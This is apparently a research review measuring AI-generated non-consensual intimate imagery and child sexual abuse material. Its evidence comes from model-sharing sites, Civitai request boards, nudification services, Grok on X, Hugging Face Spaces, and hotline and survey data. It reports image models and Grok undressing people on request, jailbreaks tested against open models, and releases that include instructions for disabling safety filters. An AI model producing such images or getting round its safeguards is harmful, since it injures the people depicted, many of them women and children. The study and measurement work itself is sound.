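The largest recent count for still images covers models rather than pictures. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites for 99 keywords and had GPT-5 classify the results. They were looking for image models whose descriptions advertised a use that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 such models, of which 95% were LoRAs. About 76% of the models offered sexual or nude content, and many of the rest offered copyrighted characters.

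Most of these models build on a handful of others. Among the 22,135 that named their base model, 36% used Illustrious, 22% used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, and 22% used Pony. Illustrious and Pony derive from Stable Diffusion XL, so at least 79% of the 22,135 trace back to Stability AI's releases. Without the same breakdown for ordinary models, we can't tell whether people prefer these three families for sexual images in particular or in general.

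Sexual content is also weaker evidence of NCII here than for video. Only 935 of the 23,947 models, or 4%, advertised the likeness of a real person. Pony specialises in non-realistic character art, according to Kamachee and colleagues, so we can infer little about deepfakes from its popularity.

Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound because they missed models with innocent descriptions and models on sites they didn't cover. But other errors inflate the total. They counted each version of a model and each copy on another site separately, and about 41% of the entries were copies that one site had taken from another. In a check of 500 models, about 12% of the harmful labels that GPT-5 assigned were wrong.

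Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in the collection (the rest were LoRAs) came with Stable Diffusion's standard safety filter, and eight of those 45 included instructions for turning it off.

### Add-ons that depict real people

A LoRA trained on one person's photographs is more direct evidence of deepfakes than a sexual model is. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted such models on Civitai by collecting everything that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". It found 34,439 models, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 times each. Four-fifths of the models also had the LoRA tag.

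The researchers then examined by hand a smaller set of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, leaving out those with few downloads. They judged from each model's name and description whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person. They found 2,083 such models, 96% of which depicted women. On Civitai, the models of women had 98% of the downloads.

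About 29% of the variants of Flux, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, depicted an identifiable person, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were of real people. These figures are from a period when Flux was new and attracting people who wanted more realistic pictures, so they may not hold for later models.

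Hawkins and colleagues found uploaders who reported making these add-ons with as few as 20 photographs, and a video tutorial advertised as giving results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Some people depicted under the "Celebrity" tag were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

It is harder to tell how many of the models are meant for sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude". In the set examined by hand, 257 of the 2,083 models (12%) also had names that suggested sexual use, mostly because the person depicted worked in pornography. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people at the time, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise this use. But someone may also want a LoRA of an actress to make a film poster. The same file can be used for either kind of image, and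 a user can combine it with a second LoRA for sexual content.

Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, reached a similar total with a different method. They gathered data on 231,252 models and 40.6 million images that users had published on Civitai by the end of 2024. Civitai had flagged 33,804 add-ons, about 15% of the models, as depicting a real person. To identify these people, the researchers extracted names from the file names and asked three language models about each one. They kept an answer only if at least two of the language models agreed on the name and country, and all three agreed on the gender. This identified 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and pornographic performers were the second largest among women.

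This method can only recognise people with a public record, so it would miss a colleague or classmate. On the request board, by contrast, Cui and colleagues classed 56% of the files as showing people who weren't celebrities, using a classifier that was right for 88 of 100 test images. The difference is probably partly technical. Celebrities have many photographs online and many people want pictures of them, so a LoRA of one is worth making and sharing. Someone who wants a video of an acquaintance can give an image-to-video model a single photograph, which leaves no add-on for researchers to count.

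Wagner and Cetinić also found that the share of published images that Civitai rated as unsuitable for general viewing rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The rating covers violence as well as sexual content, and Civitai partly relied on classifiers of a type that wrongly flags images of women more often than images of men. Users also choose what to publish, so the rise may partly reflect who was drawn to the site.

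Wagner and Cetinić also examined the captions used to train the 40,000 most downloaded models. Among models whose captions they could recover, about half had been trained on at least one sexual term, and 5.6% on terms that usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors. Many uploaders had generated the captions automatically, using software that takes its vocabulary from an anime art website. A sexual caption is therefore weak evidence of what the uploader intended, although the model may still have learned from it.

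Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, so these totals describe the site before the ban. They leave out any LoRA that its maker kept or shared privately. Download figures also don't measure how many images were made, since someone may download a LoRA and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures.

### Paid requests

Civitai also let users offer money for models or images they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests, made between October 2023 and January 2025. Most (2,984) were for LoRAs, which the buyer could reuse, and 1,475 were for finished images. Buyers paid about $6 for a mature request and $5.30 for any other, although some seem to have paid more outside the system.

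About 48% of the requests were for mature content, which was mostly sexual but could include graphic violence. This share passed half in autumn 2024. There were 323 requests (7%) for a real person's likeness, 289 of them for a woman's. Only 24 requests (0.5%) were both mature and for a real person's likeness.

The gap between 48% and 0.5% shows why sexual content should not be treated as a measure of NCII, though the gap is probably wider than it should be. Ghosh and colleagues classed a request as mature if its example pictures or text were mature, so a request for a LoRA of an actress, illustrated with ordinary photographs, counted as safe whatever the buyer planned to do with it. They also had to identify real people in the most explicit requests from the text alone, because GPT-4.1 rejected the pictures, and some requests may not have named anyone. If the researchers found most of the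 requests for real people, the true share of requests intended for NCII is between 0.5% and roughly 7%.

Consent was impossible to check. In three requests, the buyer claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, after other users objected, the buyer said the woman was his wife. Civitai had a notice for requests involving real people, which stated that only non-sexual images were allowed and explained how the person depicted could have the request removed. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people but only 58% of the sexual ones.

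A small group of users accounts for much of this activity. The most active fifth of buyers posted 56% of the requests for real people. Hawkins and colleagues found that half of the uploaders of "Celebrity" models had shared only one, while one user had shared 975. Removing the most active accounts could therefore take down a large part of the public supply.

### What models in circulation produce

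A model's name and description don't reliably show what it can do. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words often associated with abusive models and got more than 29,000 results. They acknowledge that having one of these words in its name doesn't prove what a model is for.

*Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face with three kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Earlier studies usually relied on automatic detectors to classify pictures as unsafe. Han and colleagues found that this greatly exaggerates the risk, because detectors also flag garbled pictures and pictures that don't match the request. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the result was plausible and matched the prompt.

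By that standard, many modified models kept some of their resistance to unsafe requests, even without a separate safety filter. Others had little or none. Some of these openly offered sexual content, but others looked harmless until the researchers tested them, so keyword searches would miss them.

Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models in their collection with prompts on subjects including sexual content and violence. Another AI model scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts in their own speciality, the specialised models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the general models they were built on. The small difference suggests that the general models could already produce much of this material, and that specialisation mainly made them do so more reliably. Neither study tested whether a model could depict a particular real person.

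### What developers disclose

If misuse is concentrated in a few model families, those families' safeguards matter a great deal. Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of the ten video model families they studied for anything about sexual content, and wrote to all ten developers. Only CogVideoX's developers gave them any information.

| Model family | Filtering sexual training data | Testing for sexual content | Licence terms on NCII |
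|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | one sentence | nothing | nothing |
| Stable Video Diffusion | nothing | nothing | two sections prohibit it |
| HunyuanVideo | nothing | nothing | one bullet point prohibits it |
| LTX-Video | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| SeedVR2 | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| CogVideoX | unspecified filtering, by email | unspecified tests, by email | nothing |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | nothing | nothing | two bullet points prohibit it |
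| Stable Virtual Camera | nothing | nothing | two sections prohibit it |
| Cosmos | nothing | adversarial tests for sexual content and CSAM | one sentence prohibits it |
| Mochi 1 | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The researchers also found that none of the ten developers mentioned further training to suppress sexual content or resist tampering. Nor did any mention a staged release, in which a developer watches how people use a model before releasing the weights.

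A developer that reported no safeguards may still have used some. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, and a company may filter its data without saying so.

Disclosure also doesn't track sexual use in this sample. Alibaba reported filtering its training data, yet Wan leads most of the counts. The developers of SeedVR2 and Mochi 1 disclosed nothing, and their models had almost no hits in the sexual forums. A model's purpose may explain its sexual use better than its safeguards do. SeedVR2 restores existing video. Cosmos, the only family with detailed tests, is meant for robotics and similar work, so its share of the sexual hits (under 0.1%) is not evidence that the tests helped.

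Ten model families, with so little information about each, aren't enough to establish whether safeguards reduce misuse. Kamachee and colleagues have better evidence from image models. Stability AI filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for one version of Stable Diffusion but not for the version before it.

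## What users ask for, and where they make it

Researchers can learn only a little about users from counting models. In 2026, some studied users more directly by recording what people typed into image editors and by interviewing people who make sexual content with AI. Others measured traffic to nudification services and the output of Grok. These studies show fairly clearly what people ask for, but much less clearly how much they make at home.

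### Requests to image editors on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models for download and also "Spaces", small web apps where anyone can try a model in the browser. The models often have open weights, but they run on a server, so a Space is a hosted service. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited Spaces for AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms.

On 25 June 2026, researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They used a language model to read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the finished picture, usually with Stable Diffusion's standard safety filter. None checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

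A missing filter matters less if the model itself can't produce nudity. The researchers therefore gave each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a short, plain instruction to undress her. Seven of the nine did so.

To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers also published image-editing Spaces that logged requests but generated nothing. Users uploaded a picture, typed an instruction and got an error message. In a week the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

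| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| To undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Concerning a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Concerning a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About 95% of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise were women.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound for such Spaces, because they hadn't advertised theirs for sexual content. It is probably too high as an estimate for image editing in general, because plenty of other free tools can remove a background, and people whose requests those tools refuse have a reason to try a Space. Someone who gets an error message may also reword the request and try again. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that would identify repeat users, so the 1,081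 requests may come from far fewer people.

The researchers also don't know how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people, since some may have been AI-generated. But even if three-quarters were AI-generated, about 160 requests in one week would have been attempts to sexualise a real person, on Spaces that nobody had promoted for that purpose.

### Why people make sexual content with AI

*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports interviews with 28 adults in 13 countries who make sexual text, images or audio with AI. The participants were recruited from online communities whose rules forbade sharing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), so most of what they described was lawful.

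Many interviewees wanted material they couldn't easily find elsewhere. One had spent months looking for pictures of a particular kink. Another used role-play with a chatbot to explore their gender identity. A disabled artist who had relied on volunteers could now make erotic art alone. Two sex workers hoped to generate pictures of themselves instead of paying a photographer, but the tools didn't reproduce their appearance accurately enough. Other interviewees enjoyed the technical challenge, wanted to earn money or had made friends in these communities. Some resented the filters on commercial products and took up the hobby after running into one.

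Privacy was one reason people ran models locally. One interviewee said it was the main concern for many of his friends, and that running a model on their own hardware solved the problem. Mink and colleagues note that privacy matters most to people who have stigmatised interests or live in places with strict laws.

Three of the 28 disclosed that they had made NCII:

- One got round the safeguards of commercial image models to make sexual pictures of a celebrity and a politician. This person worked as a professional tester of AI safeguards and claimed to be warning the public, but the posts contained little or no explanation.
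- One, bored with pornography, used nudification apps and trained a LoRA of a celebrity because nobody had yet made one.
- One trained a LoRA for a paying client who had supplied a folder of photographs of a stranger, and never asked what became of it.

Only the last of them ran image models at home. Sixteen of the interviewees had built their own set-up for generating images, typically by combining an open-weight model with LoRAs. Eight ran it on their own computers, seven used cloud services and one used both.

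The figure of three in 28 can't be used to estimate how common NCII is among people who make sexual content with AI, because the sample is small and leans towards enthusiasts, and people have good reasons to hide this behaviour. The interviews are better evidence that both groups use the same methods and sometimes the same communities. They also show demand that some creators refuse to meet. The developer of one sexual image generator said users requested an undressing feature more than anything else. He refused to build it and didn't let users upload photographs. Another creator turned down a client who wanted sexual pictures of a relative.

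### From celebrities to private people

Most people who use these tools to target someone may now have an acquaintance in mind, although celebrities used to dominate research on sexual deepfakes. On the request board that Cui and colleagues studied, 75% of the 16,876 requests were for people who weren't celebrities. Such people appeared in 55.8% of the board's sexual files, and in a larger share of the videos (60%) than of the images (53%).

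Cui and colleagues contrast the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of the difference comes from where researchers looked. A prominent deepfake marketplace, which closed in 2025, allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, while the request board had no such rule. The spread of tools that need only one photograph probably contributed too, and the models used fit this explanation. Stable Diffusion XL, for which people have published many celebrity LoRAs, accounted for 36% of the fully generated celebrity images but only 18% of the others.

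People on the board who ask for images usually lack the skill to make them, so they depend on "providers", who have the software and hardware. The researchers could match only 23% of requests to a reply. Sixty-one providers who used a consistent name posted 21% of all sexual files, and one of them posted 780. Requests peaked when this provider opened new threads. Some providers asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Of the 61, 17 also taught others how to generate images.

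*It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a similar division of labour between people who request material and people who make it with both web-hosted commercial models and local open-source ones. Others hire freelancers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of sexual AI work on the freelancing site Fiverr. About 83% of them advertised features that could be used for deepfakes, and some sellers would train a sexually explicit LoRA to order. Many sellers targeted customers who sell content on OnlyFans, so some of this work may depict the buyer or an invented character.

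### Nudification services

Users of nudification services don't need a provider and only have to upload a photograph to a website, app or chat bot. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 such websites in July 2024. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Half mentioned that the user should have the consent of the person shown, and fewer asked the user to confirm it. Half offered to place the person in a sexual act. The researchers recorded what the sites advertised but didn't upload any photographs, so they couldn't confirm that every feature worked.

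Five of the 20 sites also sold access through a programming interface, which lets a customer build another nudification site on the same system. The new site may not need its own model or anyone who understands one. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the team adds that most of the sites had affiliate programmes, which paid commissions of up to 50% for bringing in customers.

According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), 181 websites that could make sexual images from uploaded photographs together drew an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The largest had over nine million. Users typically got one to five free pictures, then paid $0.10 to $0.50 for each additional one. Only two of the 163 sites accessible from the United Kingdom verified that visitors were adults.

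The institute's ten most visited sites had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month, while Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports just over 10 million visits in October 2025 for ten leading nudification sites. The institute also counted face-swapping tools and general image and video editors that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors presumably wanted ordinary edits. Someone who visited three sites may appear three times in the totals, and a visit needn't produce a picture. Even at Indicator's lower figure, this is a large business, and traffic to one leading site had more than doubled since the first half of 2025.

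People can also make fake nudes with general-purpose services. Mai and colleagues cite an audit in which Daffalla, Chao and Zeng tried to put a face on a nude image using 155 face-swapping services. About 70% of the services allowed it.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue writes that nudification tools typically build on general open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, but it is unclear how many of the 181 sites do.

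### Grok

Grok, by contrast, is a closed model, which xAI built into the social network X. A user can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok then posts the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture and publish it somewhere, whereas one reply on X could do all of this.

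After xAI introduced image editing in late December 2025, users made sexualised pictures on a scale that no one had recorded before. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. They appeared over just nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and found 12,995 of them sexualised. It applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made in 11 days:

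12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the estimate included 23,000 images of children. Neither total is a count of non-consensual intimate images (NCII), because "sexualized" covers more than nudity and some users may have edited pictures of themselves.

On 9 January 2026, xAI limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. Engadget notes that the separate Grok app reportedly still allowed this. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts on X between November and 1 April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most dated from late December to 11 January, but 33,000 were from February and 15,000 from March.

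Fontana and colleagues found that Grok still sometimes complied, although the institute had the impression that it no longer did. They collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed about 50,000 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people made at a user's explicit request. After human checks, the researchers estimated the true number at about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations with images. In 60% of these cases, users had asked for more revealing pictures, and in 42% for less clothing or more nudity (some asked for both).

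The restrictions probably helped, but the fall from 65% to 3% exaggerates their effect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted sexualised images of any kind, while Fontana and colleagues counted only fulfilled requests to sexualise a real person. Publicity had also drawn people to the feature in January, and some would have lost interest without the restrictions.

Private individuals made up 23% of the people targeted in the later sample, but were the targets of 75% of requests on the image board. Celebrities made up 24% of the later sample, and people who post content for an audience made up 25%. The share of private individuals may be lower because Grok's users often edited pictures they came across on X, where people with many followers are easier to find. Someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate also has reason to avoid asking for it in public.

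### How much people make at home

Nobody has measured what share of NCII is made on people's own computers. The Wan videos on the request board could have come from a gaming computer, a rented server or a website, and a detector can't show which.

Most people who make NCII probably use hosted services, which require no technical skill or graphics card and get an enormous amount of traffic. Bouchaud and Semenzin also judge that people typically generate these images on cloud services. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind AI-generated NCII, emphasises that nudification apps let someone with no technical knowledge turn a yearbook photograph into a nude image within minutes.

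The source of most of the images is harder to establish. At its peak, Grok produced about 270,000 sexualised images a day, compared with about 590 AI-generated sexual files a day on the request board. But Grok posted its results publicly, while home users may never publish most of what they make. Local use also matters because skilled users supply others by answering requests, training LoRAs for clients or running the services themselves.

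Rules for home users and rules for model releases therefore reach different people. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people make NCII, divided as follows.

| How they make it | People | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model at home | 200 | the model's developer, or a check on the user's device |
| Open-weight model on a hosted service | 600 | the model's developer, or the service's operator |
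| Closed model on a hosted service | 200 | the service's operator, who may also be the developer |

A filter that home users couldn't remove would affect 200 people. A permanent protection built into open-weight models would affect 800, including 600 who have never downloaded a model. Rules for hosted services would also affect 800, but this group would exclude the home users and include people who use a closed model such as Grok.

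A protection in the weights may work less well against services than against home users. A casual user who finds that a new model can't draw nudity may give up. The operator of a nudification site has money at stake and can keep using an old model or hire someone to fine-tune the new one. Fine-tuning it once is enough for all 600 customers. The earlier distinction between casual and determined makers is therefore incomplete, because a determined operator can sell casual users a way around the protection.

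However, unlike home users, operators depend on other companies for web hosting, payments and a steady supply of visitors. A quarter of the visits to the ten most popular sites the institute studied came from unpaid search results, and another 16% came from links on other websites. In March 2026, the institute could still easily find nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Neither company needed to inspect anyone's computer to make the apps harder to find, though people who had already installed an app could presumably keep using it.

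## Harm on record: reports, cases and surveys

Researchers who count models and requests seldom come across a victim. Hotline staff, police and survey researchers start with an abusive picture or the person it shows, but they rarely find out which model made it. Their figures need careful reading, because newspapers and even researchers have misunderstood some of the best-known ones.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

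The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit, looks for child sexual abuse material online and works to get it taken down. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% of the videos were in Category A, the most serious category in UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

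The IWF gives the increase in videos as 26,385%:

(3,443 − 13) ÷ 13 × 100 ≈ 26,385

The percentage increase is calculated correctly, but it is so large mainly because analysts found only 13 videos in 2024. If they had found 130, the increase would have been about 2,500%. The 2024 count was probably low because AI could barely produce realistic video yet. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the AI videos that appeared on dark-web forums that year as mostly face-swaps or crude synthetic clips. In the first half of 2025, the IWF counted 1,286 videos, compared with two in the same months of 2024, according to The Japan Times. The percentage mostly reflects the arrival of usable video models, so it is a poor guide to future growth.

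About 78% of those 1,286 videos were in Category A, the most severe category. Subtracting them from the annual figures leaves 2,157 videos for the second half of the year, 57% of them in Category A. Unless the IWF revised its earlier counts, the share in Category A fell as the number of videos grew.

The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, then rose sharply in 2026. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that all AI material increased by 14% in 2025, which implies a total of about 7,040 for 2024. Nearly all of those must have been still images, and the IWF counted 4,586 still images in 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

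AI-generated images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that analysts recorded in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. About 97% of the AI-generated images showed girls. They were more likely than other abuse images to be in Category A, the most severe (23% against 15%), but also more likely to be in Category C, the least severe (64% against 50%).

None of these counts measures the number of victims, because one child can appear in many images and some images show no real child. The totals also depend on where analysts look. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that in 2023 the IWF found more than 20,000 suspected AI images on one dark-web forum in one month, although it classed only a minority as illegal.

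### Children who report faked pictures

The IWF and the charity Childline run Report Remove, which lets British under-18s report sexual images of themselves. Since 2025, children have been able to say they think a picture is fake. They did so in 397 reports in 2025 and in 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts found illegal material in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

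Unlike the image counts, these figures always involve a real child who asked for help. But they rely on the child's belief that the picture is fake, and they include pictures edited without AI. Analysts who act on a report confirm that the picture is illegal, but they don't confirm that a model made it. Some of the increase may also have come from more children noticing a new option on the form.

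### Why the American totals conflict

US law requires online companies that become aware of suspected CSAM to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. Its reporting system, the CyberTipline, received 21.3 million reports in 2025. NCMEC first said that 1.5 million of these were linked to generative AI, but later put the number at "more than 400,000". For 2024, it counted 67,000 such reports.

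Amazon accounts for most of the difference. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports came from Amazon, which had scanned pictures from the public web before training its own models. The reports contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon later had people review the material and found that 99.6% of the reports were false alarms:

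1,098,047 reports − 4,376 confirmed = 1,093,671 retracted

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page now gives the lower total and the following breakdown.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
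| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to classify | 200,000+ |

The 12,000 reports about training data exclude Amazon's, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Adding Amazon's 4,376 confirmed cases brings the total to at least 16,000. These reports concern CSAM that companies found while preparing to train a model, so they are not evidence that anyone used AI to make it.

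Only about 7,000 reports, less than 2% of the revised total, are clearly about people who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC also gives a figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, which matches the sum of 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000. The conduct in the 145,000 reports is serious because it involves abuse files, but it is unclear from the description how many new images resulted.

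The reporting form is partly to blame. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that companies tick the same box for known abuse images in training data, new AI-generated images, text prompts and uploads. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, nearly 80% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. Techdirt described most of them as known CSAM from training data, but Amazon's later review found that nearly all of its reports involved no CSAM at all, which undermines that description too.

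The misleading totals have also reached academic work. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, compares 440,000 reports of AI-generated material for the first half of 2025 with 7,000 for 2023 and 2024. NCMEC's own totals for those two years add up to 71,700. In October 2026, Tangermann's *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* still gave 1.5 million as the number of reported instances of AI-generated CSAM.

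NCMEC's labels on individual files are a better measure. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC also counts more than 275 identified children as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

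### Surveys of victims

Surveys can reach victims who never contact a hotline. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) describes the largest recent one, a survey of adults in three countries led by RMIT University in Melbourne. Researchers at Adelaide University surveyed older teenagers in Australia. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* (2026) summarises their results, as does *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), on the website of Australian politician Kate Chaney. Kale and colleagues cite surveys by Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, and by Wolbers and colleagues.

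| Survey | People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMIT | over 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the US | AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18 | 7% |
| Adelaide | 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 | online sexual victimisation involving AI before 18, of themselves or a close friend | at least 4% |
| Thorn | US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | being a victim of deepfake nude images | 1 in 17 (6%) |
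| Thorn | US victims of sexual extortion | the offender used AI to make blackmail material | 13% |
| Wolbers and colleagues | young Australian victims of sexual extortion | the blackmail material was digitally manipulated | 41% |

The RMIT survey counted people if someone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared such an image, or had threatened to release one. Men were far more likely than women to report this (10.2% against 3.8%). This is surprising because women and girls make up nearly all the targets in the counts of models, requests and images.

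Extortion may explain part of the difference. The survey counts threats, and NCMEC reports that financial extortion often targets teenage boys, so men may be frequent targets too. Women may also be less likely to find out that someone has made a fake nude of them. If a colleague makes one and keeps it to himself, the woman will answer no because she doesn't know it exists.

Mistaken answers can also distort a survey of something fairly rare, because even a small error rate matters when most respondents aren't victims. In an invented example, 295 of 7,200 respondents (4.1%) are victims, and 3% of the other 6,905 mistakenly say they are. That adds 207 people, and the survey reports a rate of 7%.

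The Adelaide result includes respondents whose close friend was a victim. If one person in a year group of 100 is a victim and three close friends know about it, four people can truthfully say yes. The 4% is therefore not the share of young Australians who were victims themselves. The survey also found that AI was involved in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse. That figure measures AI's share of the abuse, not how many young people experienced it.

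Thorn's figure of one in 17 is more direct because it concerns the teenagers themselves, though Kale and colleagues quote it without the sample size. If the rate in Britain is anywhere near as high, the 420 reports to Report Remove in half a year are a tiny fraction of the victims.

The percentages for extortion apply only to people who have experienced it. If ten out of 100 teenagers had experienced extortion, 41% of those ten would be about four teenagers. "Digitally manipulated" also covers ordinary photo editing, which may be one reason the Australian figure is so much higher than Thorn's 13%. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a figure similar to Thorn's. Among reports of financial sexual extortion where the tactics were identifiable, 11% involved threats using fabricated sexual images of the child.

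### Effects on the people in the pictures

Almost 87% of the victims in the RMIT survey reported at least one effect on their lives, in areas ranging from health and relationships to work and money. The figure doesn't measure how serious the effects were. Women reported fewer incidents but worse consequences, including fear for their safety and harm to their mental and physical health.

Much of the evidence of harm to children comes from research on photographs of real abuse. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by the IWF, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had happened. AI can prolong this harm by producing new images of the same person. The IWF found LoRAs trained on abuse images of a survivor it calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties. Another survivor worried that altered images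 could make it look as if the abuse had not harmed her.

Less is known about children whose only sexual images are fakes. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that it isn't yet clear whether AI-generated CSAM causes distinct patterns of trauma, although they expect the harms established for other CSAM to persist. They also cite a Thorn survey in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people shown. The survey measured what young people believe, so it is weaker evidence of how victims fare. Still, a realistic fake can humiliate someone much as a photograph would, particularly if classmates can't tell the difference.

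Much of this abuse happens among classmates. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudification apps. Investigators identified 11 boys who had made or circulated the images. In South Korea in 2024, coordinated groups on Telegram spread thousands of deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

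A study across three regions found that people who make sexual deepfakes often regard it as a joke, according to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. These are self-reports, and people may describe their motives as more innocent than they were.

Many young people who haven't been targeted worry that they could be. In 2026, the UK Safer Internet Centre found that 60% were concerned that someone might use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them.

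### Whether synthetic CSAM leads to further abuse

Ó Ciardha and colleagues identify seven ways in which AI-generated CSAM causes or could cause harm. The evidence for some is much more direct than for others.

| Harm | How it arises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Depicting real children | People use the likeness of a past victim, a child celebrity or a child they know | Direct: NCMEC has identified victims, and IWF analysts recognise some of them |
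| Coercion, grooming and extortion | Offenders use a fake to threaten or manipulate a child | Direct, but AI's share is uncertain |
| Normalisation | Repeated viewing makes abuse seem more acceptable | Indirect, mostly from research on other abuse material |
| Gateway to offending | People move to more extreme material, or lose inhibitions that had held them back | Indirect, mostly from research on other material |
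| Abuse by other children | Teenagers make sexual images of classmates | Direct, from surveys and police cases |
| Weaker detection | Investigators spend time working out whether a child is real | Accounts from hotlines and investigators |
| Profit | People sell images and take custom orders | Direct, from documented sales and prosecutions |

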